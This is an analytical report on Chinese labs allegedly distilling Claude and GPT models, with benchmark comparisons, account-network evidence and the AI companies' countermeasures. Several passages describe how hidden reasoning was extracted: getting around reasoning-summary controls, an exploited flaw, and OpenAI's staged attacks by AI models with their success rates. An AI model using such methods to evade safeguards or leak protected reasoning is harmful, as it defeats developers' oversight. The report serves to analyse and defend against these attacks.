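Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. The version in use in October had ten tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, Humanity's Last Exam, and tests of office work, business software automation, scientific coding, physics, long documents and factual reliability. The table shows index scores alongside the developers' own figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

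| Model | Intelligence Index, October | Terminal-Bench 4.0, developers' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 66.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57.9% or 58.2% |
| V4.1-Flash 1017 | 45 | 42.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | – |
| V4.1-Flash, September | – | 31.2% |

The index scores for Astra and Opus 5.5 come from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), who listed them on the day of Moonshot's launch. Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the same score as Astra. Willison wrote that no model with open weights, or with weights about to be released, had scored this well against the frontier before. K3's score of 44 comes from *Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, a German report on the launch by Schock (2026).

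K3.1 Pro scores 11 points higher than K3 on the October version of Artificial Analysis's index. K3's July score of 57 is higher than K3.1 Pro's, but it came from an earlier version with easier tests. Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, and every model's score drops when harder ones come in, so only scores from the same version are comparable. The two models' Terminal-Bench scores, 88.3% for K3 and 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, can't be compared either because they come from different editions.

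V4.1-Flash 1017 is clearly weaker than K3.1 Pro, scoring ten points below it and eight below Astra. It scores about the same as K3, which has five times as many parameters. Artificial Analysis judged K3 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when it came out, so DeepSeek's model is probably comparable to them too. It costs an eighth as much per task as K3.1 Pro, so it may still be the better choice for routine work.

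A single developer-reported score deserves less trust than the index, because results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes results back to it. DeepSeek was open about this. On DeepSWE, its September model scored 74.2% with a simple research harness called mini-SWE and 65.6% with OpenAI's Codex, according to DataNorth. That gap of almost nine points is nearly as large as the October gain on Terminal-Bench. K3 varied much less, scoring 67.5% with Moonshot AI's own harness and 67.3% with mini-SWE, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. With the same harness, DeepSeek's September model was already seven points ahead of K3 on this software engineering benchmark, though it did not have a lead that large on the broader index a month later.

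### Where the gains fall

Both models improved most clearly at work that takes many steps. V4.1-Flash gained almost twice as many points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as on Humanity's Last Exam. For K3.1 Pro, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, found particularly large improvements in tasks that require repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. He also listed financial analysis, 3D creation and software security among its strengths. Strength in software security is compatible with the reduced exploit-writing that Maier described, since security work also includes finding and repairing flaws.

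The gains also extended beyond agent tasks. A rise of 5.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools is substantial for a change in weights alone, because the model has to rely on its own knowledge and reasoning. K3.1 Pro's 11-point gain on the index is also evidence of broad progress, because if the ten tests counted equally, even a rise from 0 to 100% on one of them would add only 10 points.

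Improvement in mathematics is harder to judge. DeepSeek already considered mathematics a strength of the September version, and rated that model as comparable to K3 and V4 Pro in mathematics and competitive programming. A model near the top of a test has little room to improve its score, so small gains would not mean that the new training neglected mathematics.

### How far behind the closed models?

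On launch day, K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The gap widened because the American labs had released new models, and by late November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index.

Points are awkward to interpret, so analysts often convert the gap into time. They take the open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it:

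lag = date of comparison − date when a closed model first reached the same score

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. This fits the October scores, because K3.1 Pro scores about the same as Astra, which OpenAI released three months before 3 December. EconoTimes similarly reports that Moonshot took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model.

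The measured lag depends heavily on the end date. K3.1 Pro overtook Astra on the index 50 days after Astra's release, or 62 days counting to the deadline for publishing the weights. By December the same model was three months behind. A lag measured to the present grows every day until a better open model appears, and then it can shrink overnight, so "three months" is a fair description of early December but not a lasting measure of Chinese AI.

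The lag also depends on the skill. On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, about twice Raschka's figure for general ability. Epoch AI published one day before DeepSeek's update and a week before K3.1 Pro, so its estimate covers neither model. Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, so a low score on a cybersecurity test would partly reflect that decision rather than how far the company's technology lags.

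## What had Anthropic and the US government said about the same two labs and Claude?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which was then Anthropic's newest model. In September Anthropic published much larger figures for both labs. The accusations overlap but differ on which Claude model Moonshot used.

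### The February disclosure

On 23 February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese labs: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for reasoning on a wide range of tasks and for the rubric-based grades described earlier. They also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek would use these to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Moonshot's accounts concentrated on coding, data analysis, tool use, image understanding and agents that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax's accounts focused on agentic coding and tool coordination.

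Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A lab with a working collection system can evidently start collecting from a new model within a day, which makes a quick move to Astra in September more plausible.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. The evidence that DeepSeek's accounts belonged together was that they sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. To link accounts to a lab, Anthropic used IP addresses, infrastructure details and metadata sent with the requests. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing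 of the traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

If Anthropic described the metadata accurately, the metadata is strong evidence of who sent the requests, because it is unlikely to have matched several named employees by chance. It is weaker evidence of what the labs did with the replies, because Anthropic could not observe the training.

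### How labs reach a model that isn't sold in China

Anthropic says it does not sell Claude in China for national security reasons, and it also refuses to sell it to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Labs instead use proxy services, also known as "transfer stations", which often run thousands of accounts outside China.

According to Anthropic's 10 September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), these services register accounts under false identities and pay with fake or stolen cards. They also use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. A stolen key may belong to a company that has nothing to do with the campaign.

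Banning the accounts one by one achieves little. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from labs with requests from unrelated customers. Such networks also spread their traffic across the cloud platforms that resell Claude. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

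Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics maker Xiaomi. Shared accounts make attribution harder, because knowing which proxy service sent a request no longer identifies the lab behind it. Anthropic has to rely on the requests themselves and their metadata, and could mistake one lab's traffic for another's.

A lab can also get Claude's outputs without querying Claude itself. Some proxy operators, apps and routing services save their users' conversations and sell them, often without the users' knowledge. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built the service to collect conversations. That is plausible, though reselling access can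 also be a business in itself.

### The September figures

The threat report covered seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's had both risen sharply.

| Lab | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
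| MiniMax | over 13 million | none given | – |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ greatly in length, so daily averages are more useful. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot 250,000 and Alibaba 1.6 million. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba had earlier been accused of 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

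The new DeepSeek figure of 12 million exchanges weakens an objection to the February disclosure. Interconnects had fairly pointed out that 150,000 exchanges would barely be enough for a substantive experiment. The new figure is 80 times as large, and at one grade per exchange it would be enough to grade every answer in DeepSeek's R1-Zero training run twice.

The activity's growth rate is less clear, because Anthropic gave no period for its February counts and so there is no earlier daily rate to compare. Some of the increase may also come from better detection. The DeepSeek figure covers only two weeks, which may have been unusually busy, so extrapolating it to a full year would be a mistake.

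Anthropic was also less specific about these two labs than about Alibaba, which it said had distilled Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It said Moonshot had used Claude's reasoning to train "its models", but it didn't name any Moonshot or DeepSeek model. The dates would fit Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July, and DeepSeek's first V4.1-Flash, released in September, but Anthropic didn't make either connection.

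Outsiders can't check the counts. For a dating-app fraud described in the same report, Anthropic listed web domains, a network address and app names, which other investigators can look up. It published no such list for the distillation campaigns.

### What a count of exchanges measures

The software company MindStudio criticized the February figures most directly. It argued that 16 million exchanges are evidence that someone broke Anthropic's terms of service, but do not prove that any capability passed to another model. It added that real distillation needs the teacher model's probabilities, and that training on finished text transfers only style and tone.

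MindStudio is right that the number of requests can't show what a student model learned. Its second argument is wrong, because DeepSeek's own experiment with R1 used only text, and the student gained far more than a new style.

The number of exchanges is also an imprecise measure, because one exchange may be a ten-page solution with all its working, a single grade out of ten, or one step in a long agent session. If an average session took 50 exchanges, Moonshot's 23 million would amount to about 460,000 sessions, which would still be a large training set.

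Some exchanges produce no new training material. For example, Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June to Zhipu, and wrote that Zhipu had used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected. Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build their company's training infrastructure, which may have been valuable to Alibaba but isn't distillation in the sense of training a student model on a teacher's answers.

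Anthropic's totals therefore probably overstate how many separate examples the labs collected from the traffic it observed. They also leave out whatever Anthropic failed to detect or attribute, and transcripts that labs bought from resellers. Nobody outside the labs can say which error is larger. Token counts broken down by purpose would be more informative, and Anthropic has the data to produce them.

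### Customers who asked Kimi and got Claude

One allegation in September was that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. A customer would ask Kimi a question, and Moonshot would send it to Claude through a proxy service and present Claude's reply as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly also kept at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

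Anthropic found that over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged between five and six requests a day, which an ordinary user could easily send. The vast majority of the requests went to Opus, Anthropic's large model below the Fable class.

DeepSeek was more selective. It looked for customers who used its models through outside coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode, and sent some of their requests to Opus. Anthropic said DeepSeek, like Moonshot, had found a way around the control that replaces Claude's full reasoning with a summary.

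Jayaprakash (2026), reporting for Reuters, contrasted this with running queries in bulk. Live requests appeal to a lab because they come from people with real files and problems, which are hard to invent in large numbers. They also look like normal use, since real customers wrote them, and those customers get a better answer whenever Claude is the stronger model. Programming sessions are especially useful because they record how Claude works through a long task, which may be why DeepSeek singled out users of coding tools.

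The customers lost privacy as a result. One Kimi user, who Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with China's military, loaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a tracked individual was behaving abnormally. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and working login credentials from several major firms.

Some of the requests that DeepSeek relayed contained a technology company's specifications and objectives for its flagship AI programme. Others contained live credentials for a database belonging to a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry. Engineers working for a Chinese city's police sent requests about a tool that compares people's movements with police records. An American company received all this material, examined it and then described it publicly.

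Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers, and that DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware. Xiaomi, by contrast, answered its customers with its own model, saved the conversations and later replayed them through Claude to make training data.

The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, distinguished two kinds of dependence on Claude. A model trained on Claude's replies can then work without Claude, whereas a service that forwards questions needs Claude every time. The extent of Kimi's second kind of dependence is unknown because Anthropic could count the requests that Moonshot forwarded, but only Moonshot knows how many it answered itself. Relaying doesn't seem to have been Moonshot's main use of Claude. If the ten days were typical, it made up about an eighth of the traffic that Anthropic attributed to the lab.

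Rerouting could also distort judgements of how good a model is. Someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service during that period might have been testing Claude some of the time. Anthropic did not say that this affected any published benchmark. Testers can check by downloading a model's open weights and running it on separate hardware, where they know which model is answering.

### The White House claim about Fable

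The US government had accused Moonshot before it said anything about Fable. In an April cable described by Chiacu, the State Department told its diplomats to draw attention to efforts by Chinese companies, including Moonshot, to take intellectual property from American AI labs. The department argued that models made by covert distillation seem comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but don't match its full performance.

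On 22 July, days after K3 came out, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models and could switch quickly between ways of accessing them. He also said the company had used servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely" for training. Kratsios published no evidence, and CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government got its information. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, then called the alleged distillation "a heist".

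Anthropic's September report supports part of this. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges, large network of accounts and system for extracting reasoning fit the description of an organised effort with several routes of access. The report doesn't support the part about Fable. Anthropic wrote that the campaigns it had attributed to Chinese labs targeted its Opus-class models, and that only one distillation case in the report had involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. That case was presumably Zhipu's, since Anthropic describes Zhipu trying to collect Fable's cybersecurity skills and giving up because of the model's safeguards.

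Both accounts could be true. The government may have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked or didn't publish, and Moonshot could have bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Fable. US security agencies returned to the subject in a joint report in September. According to Caixin Global, the report alleged that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3 and used it in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Still, Anthropic had the best view of Fable's traffic and a strong commercial interest in reporting theft of its newest model, so the fact that it reported no Moonshot case involving Fable counts against the claim.

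Fable's release dates also gave Moonshot little time to use it for K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". But Fable 5 first went on sale on 9 June, according to Anthropic's launch post, and Chiacu reports that the government had it withdrawn about a month before K3 appeared. Moonshot could therefore have had access for some days in June as well as two weeks in July.

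Xian was also answering a claim that the officials hadn't made. The allegation in Caixin's account concerns post-training, and Moonshot could have added a late round of post-training to a model it had spent months pretraining. But a few weeks is little time to collect a large amount of Fable's output, train on it and test the result. Opus models had been available for much longer, so they are the more likely source of most of whatever K3 learned from Claude.

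Outsiders who examined K3 disagreed. The newsletter writer aiunderheaven reported in *Moonshot, Revisited* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had tested the model and concluded that Moonshot trained it on data from an older Claude model, but not from Fable 5. Users had also posted screenshots in which K3 identified itself as Claude. The screenshots suggest that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but they don't show which Claude model wrote it or how Moonshot got it, since Claude's writing is common on the internet.

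The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", was clearly part of K3's success but nowhere near the whole explanation. The post quotes one argument for distillation from Fable, based on reports that K3 was strangely weak at cybersecurity for a model so good at programming. Fable refuses many cybersecurity requests, so a model trained on its answers would have had few examples to learn from. However, the person who suggested this had seen the same weakness in other open-weight models and thought weaker reasoning was a more likely explanation. Greenblatt's test is better evidence because it could distinguish between Claude models, and its result agrees with what Anthropic later reported.

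Overall, the case that Moonshot trained on Claude is fairly good, and the case that it trained on Fable is thin.

### What the labs and Beijing replied

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot offered a detailed defence. Moonshot didn't reply to Reuters or CyberScoop in July. When US security agencies named six Chinese developers in September, none of them immediately responded to questions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's threat report, and DeepSeek didn't answer an enquiry sent outside office hours, 林 reported. Their silence is poor evidence either way, because a company facing possible US sanctions has good reasons to say nothing.

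The Chinese government responded on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard. Like Xian, the spokesperson pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. The spokesperson also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none and offered no evidence.

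The ministry's complaint about the lack of evidence was fair at the time, since Kratsios had published none. Several AI experts outside China made the same complaint, calling the accusations "political" and "reckless" in posts that Shen collected. They also argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so distillation isn't theft of intellectual property.

The complaint applies less well to Anthropic, which had by then published counts, its methods of attribution and, for Moonshot, a match with senior employees. The argument from release dates applies only to Fable, so it can't explain the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February, before Fable was on sale.

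In early September the ministry rejected the US security agencies' allegations as groundless and accused Washington of trying to monopolise the AI industry, according to an Associated Press report that 林 cites. That report came out on 9 September, a day before Anthropic's threat report, so the ministry was not responding to the claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent their customers' data to an American company.

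## What had OpenAI found before the report, and how did it protect its models?

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek more than a year before Anthropic published any figures, and repeated the accusation in a memo to Congress in February 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI described a month-long attempt to extract reasoning from its models and tied the core of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. All the activity OpenAI described took place before GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September 2026.

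### DeepSeek and R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The following week, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it declined to give details. David Sacks sounded much more certain that same week, when he spoke of "substantial evidence", but neither he nor OpenAI published the evidence. OpenAI also began raising the matter privately shortly after R1 appeared, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Taipei Times (2026).

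DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the R1 paper along with questions from eight outside reviewers and DeepSeek's answers. DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said it had trained the underlying base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text generated by OpenAI's models. However, it acknowledged that some of those web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly.

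The part about reasoning is fairly convincing. OpenAI had hidden the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, since releasing it in September 2024, so there was little for DeepSeek to copy. DeepSeek also took an Alibaba mathematics model that was older than o1, trained it with reinforcement learning alone, and found that it became much better at contest problems. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Nature that he couldn't rule out that R1 had used OpenAI examples, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method worked without them.

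The part about the base model is harder to assess. DeepSeek published the model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't tell which text DeepSeek collected by accident and which on purpose. The reply also covers only R1 and its base model, and DeepSeek has released several generations of models since.

Some American accounts treat the question as settled. Yusuf Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through "the first highly publicized distillation attack". He added that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve R1. If he meant the R1 paper, this proves little. DeepSeek says it used its own models and human annotators to make the thousands of worked examples it gave R1 before the main round of reinforcement learning. "External data" could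 mean almost any data from outside the company, including public web pages.

### The February 2026 memo

OpenAI made more specific claims in a memo to the same House committee on 12 February 2026. It published the memo that day, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

The News, a Pakistani newspaper that carried Reuters' story, quotes the main passages. OpenAI wrote that it had seen people using accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" develop ways around its access restrictions and reach its models through third-party routers and other means that hid the source of the requests. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs from American models automatically for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not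 immediately respond to Reuters.

These claims go further than those of 2025 because they concern particular employees and a system for collecting outputs in bulk. Hiding where the requests came from is weak evidence of distillation by itself, because OpenAI doesn't serve mainland China and an engineer there would have to do the same to use its models for ordinary work. Automated collection is stronger evidence, though labs also use it to compare a rival's model with their own. The memo's most important claim is therefore that DeepSeek collected the outputs for distillation, and outsiders can't verify it.

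Anthropic's first disclosure, eleven days later, lends the memo some support because it also reported that DeepSeek was systematically collecting outputs for training. But both companies were also trying to influence policy. Mahmood's footnotes give the subject of OpenAI's letter as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", which sounds more like a policy argument than an incident report.

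### The campaign of July 2026

OpenAI's post of 30 September 2026 was closer to an incident report, with dates and counts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the sequence:

- 1 July: OpenAI sees the first low-level activity.
- 24 and 25 July: more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that fit the same extraction pattern.
- 28 July: the related cluster has grown to more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI says it has fully disrupted the operation.

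It is unknown how much protected reasoning the operators got the models to reproduce. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) points out that the figure of 16,000 counts attempts, not successes.

At the peak, each user sent about four requests in two days, as an ordinary customer might. Someone who looked at one account at a time would probably have missed the campaign. The accounts through which Moonshot allegedly relayed its own customers' questions to Claude also looked like those of ordinary customers.

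The traffic OpenAI detected was small compared with what Anthropic reported. Moonshot's average daily traffic to Claude was roughly 30 times the daily rate OpenAI recorded on its two peak days. However, Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to Moonshot, while OpenAI counted only requests that tried to extract reasoning. Even a few thousand complete reasoning traces would have some value. DeepSeek needed only thousands of reasoning examples to prepare R1 for reinforcement learning, although it used far more later.

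OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, but it attributed a "core cluster" to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot. Johnson noted that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for this, and the company told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That may be a sound reason, since operators could learn from a detailed account which traces to hide next time. Still, Anthropic disclosed more in February, when it described the kind of metadata it had matched to Moonshot's senior staff.

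The best support for OpenAI's attribution is Anthropic's report that Moonshot was also extracting reasoning from Claude during the same months. But the two companies may not have reached their conclusions independently. OpenAI shares technical clues about such campaigns with other AI companies, so one company's suspicion could have influenced the other's.

OpenAI shut the campaign down 37 days before it released Astra, so the operators must have been using older models, probably from the GPT-5.6 family. The campaign is evidence that people linked to Moonshot had tried to take reasoning from OpenAI's models, which makes a later attempt on Astra more believable, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot used Astra. OpenAI did not attribute any part of the campaign to DeepSeek.

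Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, before the peak, so most of whatever the operators obtained came too late for that launch. That material could have gone into K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot post-trained over the following months. Traces of OpenAI's models in K3.1 Pro might therefore come from GPT-5.6 rather than Astra.

### What protected Astra at launch

OpenAI had several protections before Astra. It began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. In April 2025 it started asking organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. It also bans accounts that break its rules, and it shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace.

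Each barrier has a known weakness. Proxy services can place accounts in a permitted country, sometimes under false identities. Bans remove an account after it has already sent requests. Hiding Astra's reasoning doesn't stop anyone with a working account from saving its answers, code and actions.

In response to the July campaign, OpenAI improved its signup and infrastructure controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw that the operators had used. Johnson writes that outside researchers had reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, so the weakness may have outlasted the campaign. OpenAI announced the fix on 30 September, almost four weeks after Astra's release, and it isn't clear how much of this work it had finished by the release. OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability, and it shared what it knew with groups such as the Frontier Model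 Forum.

Astra also came with new safeguards, mostly against other dangers. Two days before the launch, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. The company concluded that Astra needed stronger protection during development and before release. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), broader monitoring, tighter access controls and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

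Encrypting the checkpoints makes it harder to steal Astra's weights, but distillation doesn't need them. Tighter access, broader monitoring and OpenAI's early decision to sell Astra only to businesses could have hindered a Chinese lab more. But a system designed to detect hacking might not flag a request for well-explained code.

### How well Astra kept its reasoning hidden

OpenAI later measured how easily an attacker could obtain Astra's hidden reasoning. It used six AI models as attackers, which had only the information an outside customer would have and could adapt to the target's replies. The table shows the average success rates, based on the figures in 日本時事新聞.

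| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, launch safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

By OpenAI's own measure, Astra went on sale with weak protection for its reasoning. An automated attacker succeeded more than half the time at extracting reasoning from an earlier request. This makes it plausible that a determined lab could have obtained some of Astra's hidden reasoning in September and October. The success rate is not the share of requests that leaked, though, because an attacker that adapts to replies presumably makes several tries. A lab also may not have been able to collect traces at that rate for weeks, since OpenAI looks for groups of accounts that work together and bans them.

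The improvement is about 270-fold for earlier requests and 25-fold for current ones. OpenAI ran the test itself. It changed both the model and the safeguards between the two columns, so their separate effects can't be determined from these figures. The 90 to 99% cut that Anthropic reported in October isn't directly comparable, because Anthropic estimated losses on its live platform, while OpenAI measured success in a staged test.

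The better figures are for a model released on 17 November, 25 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro. By 20 November OpenAI had begun to apply some of the newer defences to the original Astra. If DeepSeek and Moonshot took anything from Astra for their October models, they would have faced safeguards closer to those Astra had at launch.

### What a student gains from Astra's full reasoning

OpenAI also published the scores behind its finding that a student model learns more from exact reasoning traces than from summaries. The teacher was an "Astra-class" model, so this is the closest public test of what a student could learn from Astra. Both students started as copies of the same model.

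The table shows their scores on two cybersecurity tests with a limit of about 520,000 tokens, before and after the light round of reinforcement learning. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the programs inside web browsers.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
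| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student with the full reasoning did better every time. Reinforcement learning narrowed that student's lead from about 12 points to 8 on SEC-bench Pro, but widened it from 6 points to 10 on ExploitBench.

The order reversed when the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. One possible reason is that full traces teach a student to reason at length, so it may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Griot and colleagues similarly saw weaker students keep reasoning until they hit the output limit.

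OpenAI concluded that protecting the full traces limits how much capability another lab can copy. The results support that for long, difficult security work, but they cover only one student model and one training recipe. OpenAI says it is still testing others. After reinforcement learning, the student that saw only summaries still reached about three quarters of the score of the student that saw full traces on both tests, and any paying customer can collect summaries.

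### What OpenAI tightened by November

OpenAI now tries to stop extraction at two levels, the first of which is the individual request. It uses attacks that worked in the past to train its models to recognise and refuse attempts to draw out their reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers, which are AI systems that sort text into categories, check the models' inputs and outputs. They also check the instructions a model sends to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

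At the second level, OpenAI looks for connections between accounts and between their requests. When it decides that a group of accounts has broken the rules, it acts against the whole group. Webindia123 reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose significantly over the summer. The July campaign's 15,000 users fall within that weekly range.

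The frequent bans show that OpenAI is catching a lot of activity, but operators who carry on after losing thousands of accounts a week must be able to replace them cheaply.

OpenAI also restricted resellers. From 20 November, any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's review and approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that uses a model only for its own features does not need approval under this rule. The requirement came with a new version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which also explicitly bans extracting protected reasoning. OpenAI published the change on 21 October, a week before The Information's article, so the change can't have been a response to the article. The rule gives OpenAI a clear reason to cut off any unapproved reseller it finds, but proxy services that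 already sign up under false names are unlikely to apply for approval.

The defences cause problems for honest customers. With its newer models, OpenAI discards the saved reasoning if a developer's software alters earlier parts of the conversation. Many programs do this for innocent reasons, such as replacing old messages with a summary to save space. The model then has to work through the problem again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without changing what came before, and offers its own tool for shortening long conversations.

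日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI did not publish how often its new defences block legitimate requests. Anthropic says its own rate is below 0.1%, though it also charges customers for blocked requests. Without OpenAI's figure, it is hard to tell how much of the drop from 54.0% to 0.2% came from better detection and how much from refusing more requests of every kind.

OpenAI says it detected several unauthorised distillation campaigns in 2026 and plans to describe another that it recently disrupted. If the disrupted campaign took place after 3 September, OpenAI's account could include its first published evidence of attempts to extract reasoning from Astra.

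## Why would the labs turn from Claude to GPT-6 Astra?

Anthropic made Claude harder to distill in the late summer of 2026, and OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, at almost the same time. Either could explain a move to Astra. If the labs switched because of Anthropic's defences, their requests to Claude should have continued for a while and mostly failed. If they switched because Astra was stronger, their requests should have dropped soon after 3 September, whatever Anthropic did.

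The dates do little to distinguish the two explanations, because Anthropic's main new check applied to accounts created from 31 August, three days before Astra went on sale. Weekly counts of attempts on both platforms would settle which is right, but Anthropic's published counts for DeepSeek and Moonshot end in July, and OpenAI has published none for Astra.

The labs may not have stopped distilling Claude. The Information called Astra the "top distillation target" in its October headline, but a lab can have several targets at once.

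### How Anthropic protects Claude's reasoning

Anthropic gives most customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and withholds the full text. In June 2026, the blogger patrick reported in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* (2026) that the session logs of Anthropic's programming tool contained a 600-character signature but no readable reasoning. Anthropic adopted this practice long before September, so it can't explain a change that month.

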